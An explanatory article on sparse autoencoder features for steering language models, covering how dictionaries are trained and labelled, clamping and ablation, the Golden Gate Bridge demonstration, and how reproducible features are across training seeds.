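# How reliable are sparse autoencoder features for steering language models?

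## What is a dictionary feature, and how is it used to steer a model?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. This set is called the SAE's dictionary, and each unit in it is a feature. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as baseball, bugs in computer code or famous bridges. A person can therefore try to control a language model by finding the feature with the right name and turning it up or down while the model runs. Steering means changing a model's activations in this way to change its output. It requires no further training and no change to the prompt.

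Researchers disagree about how well features work for steering. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes SAEs as a standard tool that nonetheless fails in systematic ways. Even *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), which defends feature steering, finds that it performs somewhat worse than a plain written instruction to the model. Much of the disagreement stems from what a feature is and how it gets its name.

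### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token. These numbers are the activations. In a transformer, the design behind today's chat assistants, each layer has two main components: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block or MLP, which works on each token separately. Both take in the current vector and add their output to it. The running total is the residual stream. After layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling, it is

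h_ℓ = h₀ + (everything that the attention and MLP components of layers 1 to ℓ have added),

where h₀ is the vector that the token started with. Since the stream is a sum, an experimenter can add a term too, and the later layers will process it along with the rest. Steering works by exactly this route.

No operation in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates, so there is little reason to expect any one of them, such as coordinate 57, to mean anything. The linear representation hypothesis holds instead that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, that how far an activation extends along the direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and that adding more of the direction pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which this is true of all concepts, from a weak version, in which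 it is true of some. The weak version has decent support, since simple linear detectors work for many concepts and pushing activations along a single direction does change behaviour. The evidence against the strong version includes several findings of representations that are nonlinear or spread over several interacting subspaces.

Under the superposition hypothesis, a model also represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can hold many more that are nearly at right angles. A model can use these extra directions if few concepts are present at once, but they interfere with one another. If two directions of length one have a cosine similarity of 0.1, adding ten units of the first also adds one unit along the second. Superposition would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated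 things, but it is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to unrelated things even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own, and that dictionary methods can produce interpretable features where there is no superposition. An interpretable dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model stores its concepts in superposition.

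### The autoencoder

Suppose both hypotheses are roughly right. Then each activation is a sum of a few directions from a long unknown list, and the job is to recover the list. Neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers worked on this problem, sparse coding, decades before language models. An SAE tackles it with two layers. The encoder turns an activation x into one non-negative number per feature, most of them zero:

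f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The decoder builds an approximation of x from those numbers:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Row i of W_enc is the pattern that makes feature i fire. Column i of W_dec, written dᵢ below, is the direction that feature i contributes when it does. The b terms are learned offsets, and σ is a function that zeroes most of its inputs. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x)).

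The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, S, penalises activations that use too many features, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained three SAEs on the middle layer of the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features fired, and the reconstruction captured at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activations. In the largest SAE, roughly 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

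The natural sparsity penalty is L0, the count of active features. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so ordinary training cannot use it directly, and designs differ in how they get round this. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, compare four:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative values to zero and penalises the sum of the activations.
- TopK keeps the k largest activations on each token and zeroes the rest.
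- BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest activations across a batch of n tokens, so that some tokens get more features than others.
- JumpReLU zeroes every value below a threshold that it learns for each feature, and penalises L0 itself by means of an estimated gradient.

The L1 penalty increases with the size of activations as well as their number, so features activate more weakly than they should. Training can also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling every decoder direction. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at one, which also helps with steering because an activation of 2 then means two units of the direction.

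JumpReLU addresses the first problem. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) consider a feature whose encoder value is high when its concept is present and low, though not always negative, when it is absent. A plain ReLU lets the low positive values through as false activations. Lowering the offset removes them but also reduces every true activation by the same amount. JumpReLU instead sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves higher values unchanged. BatchTopK lets the number of active features vary between tokens, whereas TopK fixes it. Bussmann and colleagues saw a single active feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. BatchTopK also lets the experimenter choose the average number of active features per token (L0) in advance, which takes a compute-intensive search with JumpReLU.

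These choices affect how well an SAE reconstructs activations more than how interpretable its features are. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had people and language models judge randomly chosen features from JumpReLU, TopK and a third recent design, and the features from all three were rated about equally interpretable. Two public collections supply SAEs for open models. Gemma Scope, for Google's Gemma 2, uses JumpReLU, and Llama Scope, for Meta's Llama 3.1, uses TopK.

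A sparse autoencoder's training loss favors features that help reconstruct the language model's activations with few features active at once. The loss has no term for whether a feature matches a human concept, or for what the language model goes on to write. For steering, this omission probably matters more than the choice of autoencoder variant, because someone has to test whether a feature matches a concept and whether increasing the feature makes the model produce that concept.

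A feature also has an encoder and a decoder, which can point in different directions. Jørgensen and Hansen describe the encoder as detecting and the decoder as generating. They take the decoder direction as the feature's representation, because an encoder can detect something well without pointing in its direction. Steering uses the decoder direction, but labels mostly come from observing what activates the encoder.

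### Where the labels come from

An SAE's features have numbers but no names. With millions of them, labeling by hand is impractical, so researchers use a language model. They run a large body of text through the model being studied and its SAE, collect the passages on which a feature fires most strongly, and mark the tokens where it fired. They then ask a language model what the passages have in common and use its answer as the feature's label.

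There are several ways to score a label. In one, a language model uses the label to predict how strongly the feature will fire on passages that weren't used to write the label. Templeton and colleagues did this with Claude 3 Opus for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, and the features scored significantly better. In another, called detection, the language model uses the label to pick out the passages in a mixed set on which the feature fires. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) uses scores of this kind to compare features across training runs.

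Templeton and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus rate individual activations from 0 (the label has nothing to do with the text) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies it). They used about 1,000 activations for each of four features, chosen because they were easy to interpret. The labels fitted strong activations very well and weak ones less well. For instance, the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and on similar bridges. They argue that strong activations have the most effect on the model, which is a fair point, but weak activations can be much more common. The LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security, since the bridge is irrelevant most of the time the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active.

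All these scores are good at catching a feature that activates on the wrong text, but much worse at catching one that fails to activate on text about its concept, because that requires an unbiased sample of such text. Templeton and colleagues say they had trouble measuring this second kind of error. Their basic check was to give the model the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language. This is reassuring for a landmark with a fixed name, but it is little evidence about features for concepts such as deception or sarcasm.

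Jørgensen and Hansen get around the shortage by using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which users have already labelled with tags. They measure the fraction of each post's tokens on which each feature fires. A feature flags a post as having a tag when that fraction passes a threshold. They then score each pairing of feature and tag by combining precision (the share of flagged posts that carry the tag) with recall (the share of tagged posts that the feature flags), with a correction for rare tags. High precision with low recall suggests that the feature covers only part of the topic. This method can only find concepts that somebody has made tags for.

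A feature's label can also come from its decoder direction. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, project this direction onto the model's vocabulary and list the 20 tokens it favours most. These tokens describe what the feature might make the model write, which may not match a description based on the texts that activate the feature.

A feature can have a plausible label without being meaningful. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an experiment by Heap and colleagues, who trained SAEs on a transformer with random weights. The transformer had learned nothing, but the SAEs still produced features with plausible automatic labels.

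### Three ways to intervene

Say that feature i has a direction dᵢ of length one and currently fires at fᵢ. The simplest intervention adds a fixed amount α of the direction to the activation:

x′ = x + α dᵢ

The encoder plays no part here. The experimenter could delete the rest of the SAE and keep the one vector.

Clamping sets the feature to a chosen value c, whatever its current value. Templeton and colleagues first split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the part it misses, e = x − x̂. They replace fᵢ with c, run the decoder, and add e back unchanged. All the other features cancel out, which leaves

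x′ = x + (c − fᵢ) dᵢ.

Without e added back, the model would receive the SAE's imperfect copy of its activation, and any change in behaviour might come from errors in that copy rather than from the steering.

Ablation removes the feature's contribution, and is the same as clamping to zero:

x′ = x − fᵢ dᵢ

In this example, a feature has an activation of 2 on one token and 0 on the next. The last two columns show how many units of the feature's direction each intervention adds.

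| Intervention | Formula | Where the feature fires at 2 | Where it is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10 | x + 10 dᵢ | +10 | +10 |
| Clamp to 10 | x + (10 − fᵢ) dᵢ | +8 | +10 |
| Ablate | x − fᵢ dᵢ | −2 | 0 |

Adding does not depend on the feature's current value, so the first token ends up with 12 units from this feature and the second with 10. Clamping sets both to the same value. Ablation does nothing on the second token, which is right only if the concept is absent there. If the concept is present but the feature missed it, ablation leaves it in the activation. Turning a concept up therefore works even where the encoder fails to fire, but removing it requires the encoder to fire every time the concept is present.

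In practice the pushes are large. Templeton and colleagues clamp at every token position and measure strength in multiples of the feature's highest activation on the SAE's training data. They typically tried values between −10 and 10 times that maximum. A negative value, which no encoder would output, pushes the activation in the opposite direction. Interesting results usually required values outside the feature's natural range. They guess that this is because several related features normally fire together for a concept, and a single feature has to make up for the missing ones. At around 100 times the maximum, the model broke down, for example by repeating one token indefinitely. At high strengths, the choice between adding and clamping barely changes the size of the push. If a feature has a maximum of 5 and already fires at 2, clamping it to ten times the maximum adds 48 units, while adding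 ten times the maximum adds 50.

Steering strengths from different papers are not directly comparable. Arad and colleagues add a multiple of the largest activation that any feature has at that point in the text, and their formula uses the edited reconstruction without adding back the missing part e. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp each feature to a raw value between 100 and 575, choosing the best value for each one separately. A "steering factor of 10" can therefore mean different things in different papers, and a feature that fails at one group's setting might work at another's.

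### The Golden Gate Bridge

Most of the public interest in feature steering goes back to the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues reported that clamping this feature to ten times its maximum activation made the model identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic then put a steered version online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would suggest spending ten dollars to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and when asked for a love story it would write about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

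The result was decent evidence that the bridge feature had been named correctly. The researchers had chosen the name only from the texts that activated the feature. When they switched it on in conversations unrelated to bridges, the model behaved as the name suggested. Other features passed the same check. When the researchers clamped a feature for errors in code to three times its maximum activation, the model responded to a correct program with an invented error message. When they clamped it to minus five times the maximum, the model responded to a program with a misspelled variable by giving the output the program would have produced without the mistake.

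Anthropic called the bridge intervention a "precise, surgical change" and said it hoped the same technique, applied to features for dangerous code, criminal activity or deception, could help make models safer. But the research paper stated that the work did not show any feature to be useful for safety. In a follow-up, Anthropic described the early steering experiments as qualitative and asked whether the method would reliably change a model's behaviour on quantitative evaluations.

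### What a dependable control would need

Templeton and colleagues tried to show that, for each feature they examined, the concept is present when the feature is active and intervening on the feature produces relevant behaviour. Both claims hold up well for the bridge feature, at least at high activations. Relying on a feature to control a model requires more evidence than that, and four tests cover most of what is needed.

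1. Retraining finds the feature again. An SAE starts from random weights. If a second run on the same activations yields a different set of features, the one in hand may be just one of many workable ways to divide up the same activity, and anyone who retrains the SAE has to find and check their controls afresh.

2. The feature covers its whole concept. A feature for deception that fires on lies in fiction and stays silent on lies about test results is a poor alarm, and ablating it would leave the second kind of lie in place.

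3. The feature causes what its label says. A label that comes from activating texts describes when the feature fires. What the model writes when someone amplifies the feature is a separate fact, and it takes an intervention to find out.

4. Steering with the feature changes little else. A Claude that brings up the bridge while giving sound advice about ten dollars is under some control. One that can no longer give the advice has lost something its user wanted, and a strong push at every token, along a direction that overlaps slightly with thousands of others, has plenty of ways to cause such a loss.

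## Does retraining the dictionary give the same features?

Retraining reproduces only some of the features. Researchers test this by training two SAEs on the same activations and changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights. Some features reappear almost unchanged, and others have no counterpart. Published estimates of the share that reappears range from under 2% to over 90%. Much of that variation comes from how researchers decide that two features are the same.

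### Matching two dictionaries

The features of an SAE have no natural order. If you swap the encoder rows and decoder columns of features 12 and 9,000, the SAE will compute exactly what it did before. Comparing feature 12 of one SAE with feature 12 of another is therefore pointless, and you first have to match each feature with a counterpart in the other SAE.

Researchers usually compare two features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Two random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035, so high values rarely arise by chance. Most studies count two features as a match if their cosine is 0.7 or above, which means an angle of about 45 degrees or less. This threshold is fairly generous, since at 0.7 only 49% of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

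Researchers match features between two SAEs in two ways. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature of SAE A with the most similar feature of SAE B, so two features of A can share a partner. One-to-one matching uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity that uses each feature at most once. Suppose feature A1 has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.1 with B2, while A2 has 0.8 with B1 and 0.2 with B2. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both with B1 and counts two matches. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, and counts only the first as a match because 0.2 is too low.

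In real dictionaries such collisions make little difference. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both methods, and the two sets of matched features overlapped by 98%. Whether the matching rule also compares encoders matters far more, because a feature's decoder direction can recur when the pattern that makes it fire does not. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) compared SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. About 48% of the features had a decoder match at a threshold of 0.7, but only 1.7% counted as shared when the encoders had to match too.

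### How many features come back

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a strict rule for counting features as shared. They computed one Hungarian matching from the decoders and another from the encoders, and counted a feature as shared only if both gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. On a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features in an SAE with 131,000 features were shared. On Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, 42% were shared in an SAE with about 33,000 features.

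The cosine similarities on Pythia formed a high cluster and a low one, which suggests that most features either have a real counterpart or have none. The share of features without a counterpart falls slowly as more SAEs are trained. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight, and the best-fitting curve for this share levelled off above zero.

Features without counterparts have lower label scores on average, but some are easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model using that label could pick out the right passages with 86.5% accuracy. Its assigned partner in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and fired on characters embedded inside longer words. Someone looking for a feature to steer legal citations might therefore find one in the first dictionary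 but not in the second.

Gerasimov and colleagues worked with many more runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, OpenAI's small model from 2019, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 fire on each token. All the SAEs had the same training data in the same order. Taking one SAE as the anchor, they estimated a reappearance probability for each of its features:

p̂ᵢ = (1/N) Σₖ 1[maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, dⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾) ≥ 0.7]

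Here N is 95, k runs over the other SAEs, and dⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the direction of feature j in SAE k. The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A feature with a close enough neighbour in 57 of the 95 other SAEs has a p̂ of 0.6.

The mean was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its p̂ is at least 0.95 and unstable if its p̂ is at most 0.05. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable.

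A mean of 0.75 also implies that, on average, 75% of the anchor's features have a match in any one other run, so it can be compared with Paulo and Belrose's 30%. The matching rule explains some of the gap, because Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoders. The two studies also used different models and read activations from different places. Gerasimov and colleagues used the residual stream of GPT-2, while Paulo and Belrose used a feed-forward block of Llama.

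The Llama SAE also has eight times as many features as the GPT-2 SAEs, and in Paulo and Belrose's experiments on Pythia, the overlap fell as the dictionary grew. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in artificial data with known true directions. When an SAE had 160 features to learn 80 true ones, the learned directions matched the true ones closely, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but different runs matched one another at only 0.77. An SAE with more features than it needs has several acceptable ways to represent the same direction, and different runs learn different ones.

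The effect of dictionary size varies by model. When Gerasimov and colleagues quadrupled the dictionary to 65,536 features, the stable share at layer 7 of GPT-2 barely changed. At layer 7 of Pythia 160M, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47%. In Gemma 2 2B, the unstable share stayed below 5% at every layer and size they tried. The published results do not show how much each cause contributes to the gap between 30% and 75%, but they are consistent with both figures being correct.

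Longer training makes features more stable, up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. Reconstruction error is not a reliable check on whether features will recur. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that after short training, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between decoder directions from different seeds is still within 1.5% of that expected from random directions.

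### TopK or ReLU?

Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less stable across seeds than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies had reported that more than 90% of features recurred in GPT-2, but they used ReLU and smaller dictionaries. In the 2026 version of their paper, Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK is less stable because the SAE loss has many local optima and TopK may make this worse, since its output jumps whenever a feature enters or leaves the top k.

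Gerasimov and colleagues saw the same ordering on GPT-2. Their comparison also puts a price on stability:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

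Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. ReLU has hardly any unstable features, but its explained variance is about six points lower than TopK's. JumpReLU seems the better compromise, since its explained variance is less than one point lower than TopK's and it has about a third as many unstable features as TopK.

Song and colleagues got the opposite ranking. They trained seven types of SAE on Pythia 160M, and TopK and BatchTopK were the most consistent, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.80 for TopK after one-to-one matching. The disagreement may come partly from their measure, which averages over every matched pair of features. Their ReLU dictionaries had many rarely active features that matched poorly, and these lowered the average. They also tuned each type of SAE to maximize its consistency. Stability therefore depends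 on other settings as well as the activation function, and anyone who relies on it should measure it for the dictionary they are using.

### What the unstable features contain

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable features matter by deleting either N random stable features or 4N random unstable ones from the reconstruction. They deleted more unstable features to compensate for the fact that these fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable features) and tend to fire more weakly. They then measured the explained variance and how well GPT-2 predicted the next token when it ran on the altered reconstruction. Deleting stable features worsened both measures much more.

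So the features that fail to recur carry little of what the model normally uses, on average. This is only partly reassuring for steering, because a feature that rarely fires adds little to an average over ordinary text even if it is important when it does fire. Deleting a feature also shows its effect at its natural strength, whereas steering often pushes a feature to several times its natural maximum.

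The labels differ as well. Unstable features mostly respond to spelling. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of their labels, compared with 11.3% of the labels for stable features, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% of unstable labels and 32.0% of stable ones. A typical unstable feature fires on words starting with "Tor", and a typical stable one fires on "no longer" and similar negations. Given 100 examples marked stable or unstable, OpenAI's GPT-5 could sort new features into the two groups with 88% accuracy from their labels alone. This is mildly good news for steering a model towards a topic or a tone, because few people would want to steer with the typical unstable feature.

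Measuring stability can also reveal a failure that label scores miss. Gerasimov and colleagues ran their own version of Heap and colleagues' experiment on a transformer with random weights. Label scores could still be high, but the share of stable features fell sharply. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore propose stability across seeds as a practical filter for features.

A feature that doesn't reappear in the next run may have been noise, but the new SAE may also be describing the same region of activation space with different axes. Suppose one run learns three directions at right angles, and another learns a direction that mixes all three equally. The mixture has a cosine of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with each of them, so it fails the 0.7 test against all three even though it lies entirely within the space they span.

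The evidence favours this second explanation for many unstable features. Gerasimov and colleagues found the subspace that best captures the unstable directions from one SAE. That subspace captured the unstable directions of other SAEs almost as well as those SAEs' own best subspaces did. The subspace stayed largely the same across seeds, although the individual directions changed.

The subspace that the unstable features occupy is large. Its effective rank, which measures how many dimensions a set of directions really uses, was between 59% and 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions (about 450 to 500), compared with about 80% for stable features. Knowing that an unstable feature came from this subspace is therefore very little help in working out what it does.

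To show that the mechanism can work, Gerasimov and colleagues built a toy dataset in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions. They spread 80 of the directions freely and confined the other 20 to a single plane. SAEs trained on this data recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time. The 20 directions in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, though the SAEs still reconstructed the plane itself.

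A theorem that Song and colleagues borrow from sparse coding explains why. Under this theorem, a dictionary is unique, apart from the order and length of its directions, if the reconstruction is perfect, the data cover enough combinations of features, and no activation has two different sparse codes (the spark condition). Twenty directions in a plane violate the spark condition because any one of them is a weighted sum of two others, so the SAE can build the same activation from one feature or two. Concepts that occupy several dimensions are one natural source of such crowding. The theorem doesn't guarantee uniqueness for real SAEs, because their reconstructions are imperfect and because it requires k × C(F, k)² examples for F features with k active, which is already 940,800 when F is 16 and k is 3.

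Toy data can only show that crowded directions are enough to cause instability. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

### Whether a matched feature does the same job

If a control built on one SAE is to survive retraining, switching off the matched feature in the new SAE should change the model's output in the same way. It is not enough for the two features to have similar directions. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this, though in vision models rather than language models. It used DINOv2 and SigLIP, encoders that cut an image into patches and turn each patch into a vector. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, sampled 128 features from each SAE, and matched them one-to-one with features in each of the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

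For each pair, Li ablated the original feature and recorded the change in the encoder's output, δ. Li then ablated the matched feature instead and recorded that change, δ′. The output error is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²,

with both sums running over the same images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, meaning that the difference between the two effects is no more than half the size of the original effect.

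The pass rate was 12% at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a dictionary of 3,072 features. A dictionary twice that size at the same layer, which Li had used to develop the test, reached 41%. No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, or when Li kept the trained SAEs and shuffled the matches. Matching therefore finds features that do the same job, but it also pairs many that do not. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with decoder and encoder cosines both above 0.7 failed.

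To see how a pair can point the same way and still fail, consider what the two features add at the edited layer. On each token a feature adds its activation times its direction, so two features make the same contribution only if they also fire on the same tokens and equally strongly. Call the activations of the two features f and f′ and their directions d and d′. Expanding the squared difference between their contributions and dividing by the size of the first gives Li's layer error:

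Σ‖f′d′ − f d‖² / Σf² = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine of the two directions, ρ is the cosine of the two lists of activations across tokens, and r is the size of the second list divided by the size of the first. If two features are equally strong overall (r = 1), point nearly the same way (c = 0.95), and have ρ = 0.95, the error is 2 − 2 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.195, which is within the 0.25 bound. If ρ is only 0.8, the error rises to 2 − 2 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the pair fails.

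The formula also shows that the usual threshold of 0.7 is lenient. At c = 0.7, the error is at least 0.51, whatever the strengths and even if both features fire in perfect proportion on the same tokens. A study that uses this threshold will count many pairs as matches even though their ablations are not interchangeable.

Adding a direction is less sensitive to retraining than ablating a feature, because it doesn't use the encoder. If someone adds the same amount of d′ in place of d, then r and ρ are both 1 and the error is 2 − 2c, which is 0.10 at a cosine of 0.95 but 0.60 at a cosine of 0.7. Li tested only ablation, so this is a calculation about the edited layer, and the effect on the output remains uncertain. But it suggests that amplifying a concept should still work after retraining more often than removing it.

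The layer error was a good screening tool. Predicting that a pair would pass the full test whenever its layer error was at most 0.25 was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. At layer 6 of DINOv2, computing the layer error took about a hundredth of a second per pair, compared with a second to run the later layers. It does not replace the full test, since one pair still had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451 on images not used to select it.

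One of Li's results is hard to reconcile with the idea that training runs merely choose different axes for the same space. If that were the only difference, a combination of several features from the second SAE should be able to replace a missing feature. Li tried combining up to eight features, then a weighted sum of the whole dictionary. For pairs that had failed to match well, even the weighted sum passed at most 11 times in any setting, out of between 544 and 2,048 pairs. This is probably because the second SAE's features fire on the wrong tokens, so they can't reproduce the effect of an ablation even if their directions span the right space.

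All of this evidence comes from vision models, and in one case the SAE is unusually dense, with an average of 552 features active per token at layer 6 of DINOv2. The pass rates should not be carried over to language models, but the formula can be, since it depends only on how SAEs are built.

### Making features more repeatable

Perhaps the most direct remedy is to train several SAEs and keep the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 features most likely to reappear. After brief tuning on about 2 million tokens, the new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features.

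The main drawback is having to train extra SAEs, although a modest number is enough. During the tuning, some features again became less likely to reappear across SAEs, which suggests that less stable directions help somewhat with reconstruction. The average label score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, but the new dictionary did slightly worse on two tests in which experimenters ablate features to change what a simple classifier predicts from the activations. Scores fell from 0.269 to 0.258 on one test and from 0.107 to 0.090 on the other. These drops are small, but the tests are closer to steering than a label score is.

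Pooling also favours common features. In Song and colleagues' TopK dictionaries for Pythia 160M, the rarest features had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their matches, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent. Song and colleagues warn that an emphasis on consistency could sideline features for minority groups or for languages with little training text. The same would apply to features for a rare behaviour that someone wants to control because it is dangerous.

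Jedryszek and Crook tried a method that takes less compute, adding a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights to the usual limit on active features. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M with three seeds. Among features still alive after training, the share that met Paulo and Belrose's strict rule rose from under 2% to about 35% with the penalty.

They then tested steering directly on 300 randomly chosen live features from each of two SAEs, one with the penalty and one without. They added each feature's direction during text generation on three prompts, and GPT-5.1 judged whether the output had moved towards the feature's label. The success rate rose from 6.3% without the penalty to 13.0% with it. Label scores also predicted steering success better with the penalty, though the correlation was still weak (0.14, up from 0.06).

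But the penalty also killed about 90% of the features, leaving 1,699 of 16,384. And the 13.0% success rate covers only features that received a valid label, which was 185 of 300 with the penalty and all 300 without it. If the 115 features without labels count as failures, the success rate with the penalty is 72 out of 900, or 8%. At those rates, roughly 140 features would work on a given prompt with the penalty and about 1,000 without it, though many of those 1,000 may be near-copies. The penalty seems to make a randomly chosen, labelled feature more likely to work, but it leaves fewer working features to choose from.

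The improvement in stability is better supported. Around 600 live features met the strict rule with the penalty, compared with at most about 330 without it, so the higher share is not just the result of a smaller total. Still, the penalty's main effect may be to set a sensible dictionary size. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn much the same ones, but they did not test this. The baseline of under 2% is also oddly low compared with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on Pythia 160M with the same rule, so some of the gain may be recovery from unusual instability.

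### Does a useful dictionary have to be repeatable?

In *Position*, the first version of their paper, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) urged researchers to prioritise consistency and report it routinely, mostly for practical reasons. Labelling thousands of features takes a lot of work, and if the features change with the seed, researchers must repeat it for every new SAE. Circuits and steering methods built from such features are also hard for others to reproduce. When an SAE's training data is private, recurrence across runs is one of the few signs that a feature is more than an accident of one run.

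Given the same instability, Paulo and Belrose instead recommend treating an SAE as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, one of many possible. On this view, there may be no single correct list of features, and a dictionary should be judged by what people can do with it. Song and colleagues reply that a practical decomposition is more useful when its parts are stable, and that claims about causes or safety need to be supported by measured stability.

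The two sides have since moved closer. In the 2026 version, Song and colleagues ask for consistency to be reported alongside reconstruction and sparsity, but accept that a one-off project may do better to use its compute for longer training. They also stress that a consistent dictionary can still misrepresent the model, since two SAEs with the same bias will make the same mistake.

The pragmatic view is strong for steering, because a steering vector that has passed its tests still works after someone trains a new SAE. Neither the vector nor the model has changed. Seed dependence is a much bigger problem when someone searches a dictionary for a feature and doesn't find it. When a third of a dictionary's features have no counterpart in eight other runs, the lack of a deception feature in one SAE is weak evidence that the model has no direction for deception.

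## Does each concept have one feature?

A concept usually doesn't have exactly one feature, and the number depends on the size of the SAE's dictionary. A concept with one feature in a small SAE often has several in a larger one, where a single feature may also combine several concepts.

### How one feature becomes several

A concept that has one feature in a small SAE can have several in a larger one. For example, a small SAE might have a single feature for mathematics. This feature adds the same direction for text about algebra and text about geometry, so the reconstruction misses whatever distinguishes the two. A larger SAE has room for a feature for each, so it can reconstruct the activations for both kinds of text more closely while still using one feature at a time. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) uses this example to explain feature splitting, which *Towards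 Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) first described. In the 2023 paper, a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, became three features in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text.

In the ideal case, the narrow features divide up the broad one with almost no overlap between any two of them. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes this as θ ≈ θ₁ ∪ … ∪ θᵣ, where θ is the broad feature and θ₁ to θᵣ are the narrow ones. Real splits are often messier. The broad feature may remain alongside the narrow ones but stop firing on some of the cases they cover, a failure known as absorption.

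Chanin and colleagues detect splits with k-sparse probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to recognise a concept from activations, and a k-sparse probe can use only k features. The researchers trained probes to recognise a token's first letter, raising k from 1 to 15, and scored each probe by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). They count a split when one more feature raises F1 by more than 0.03.

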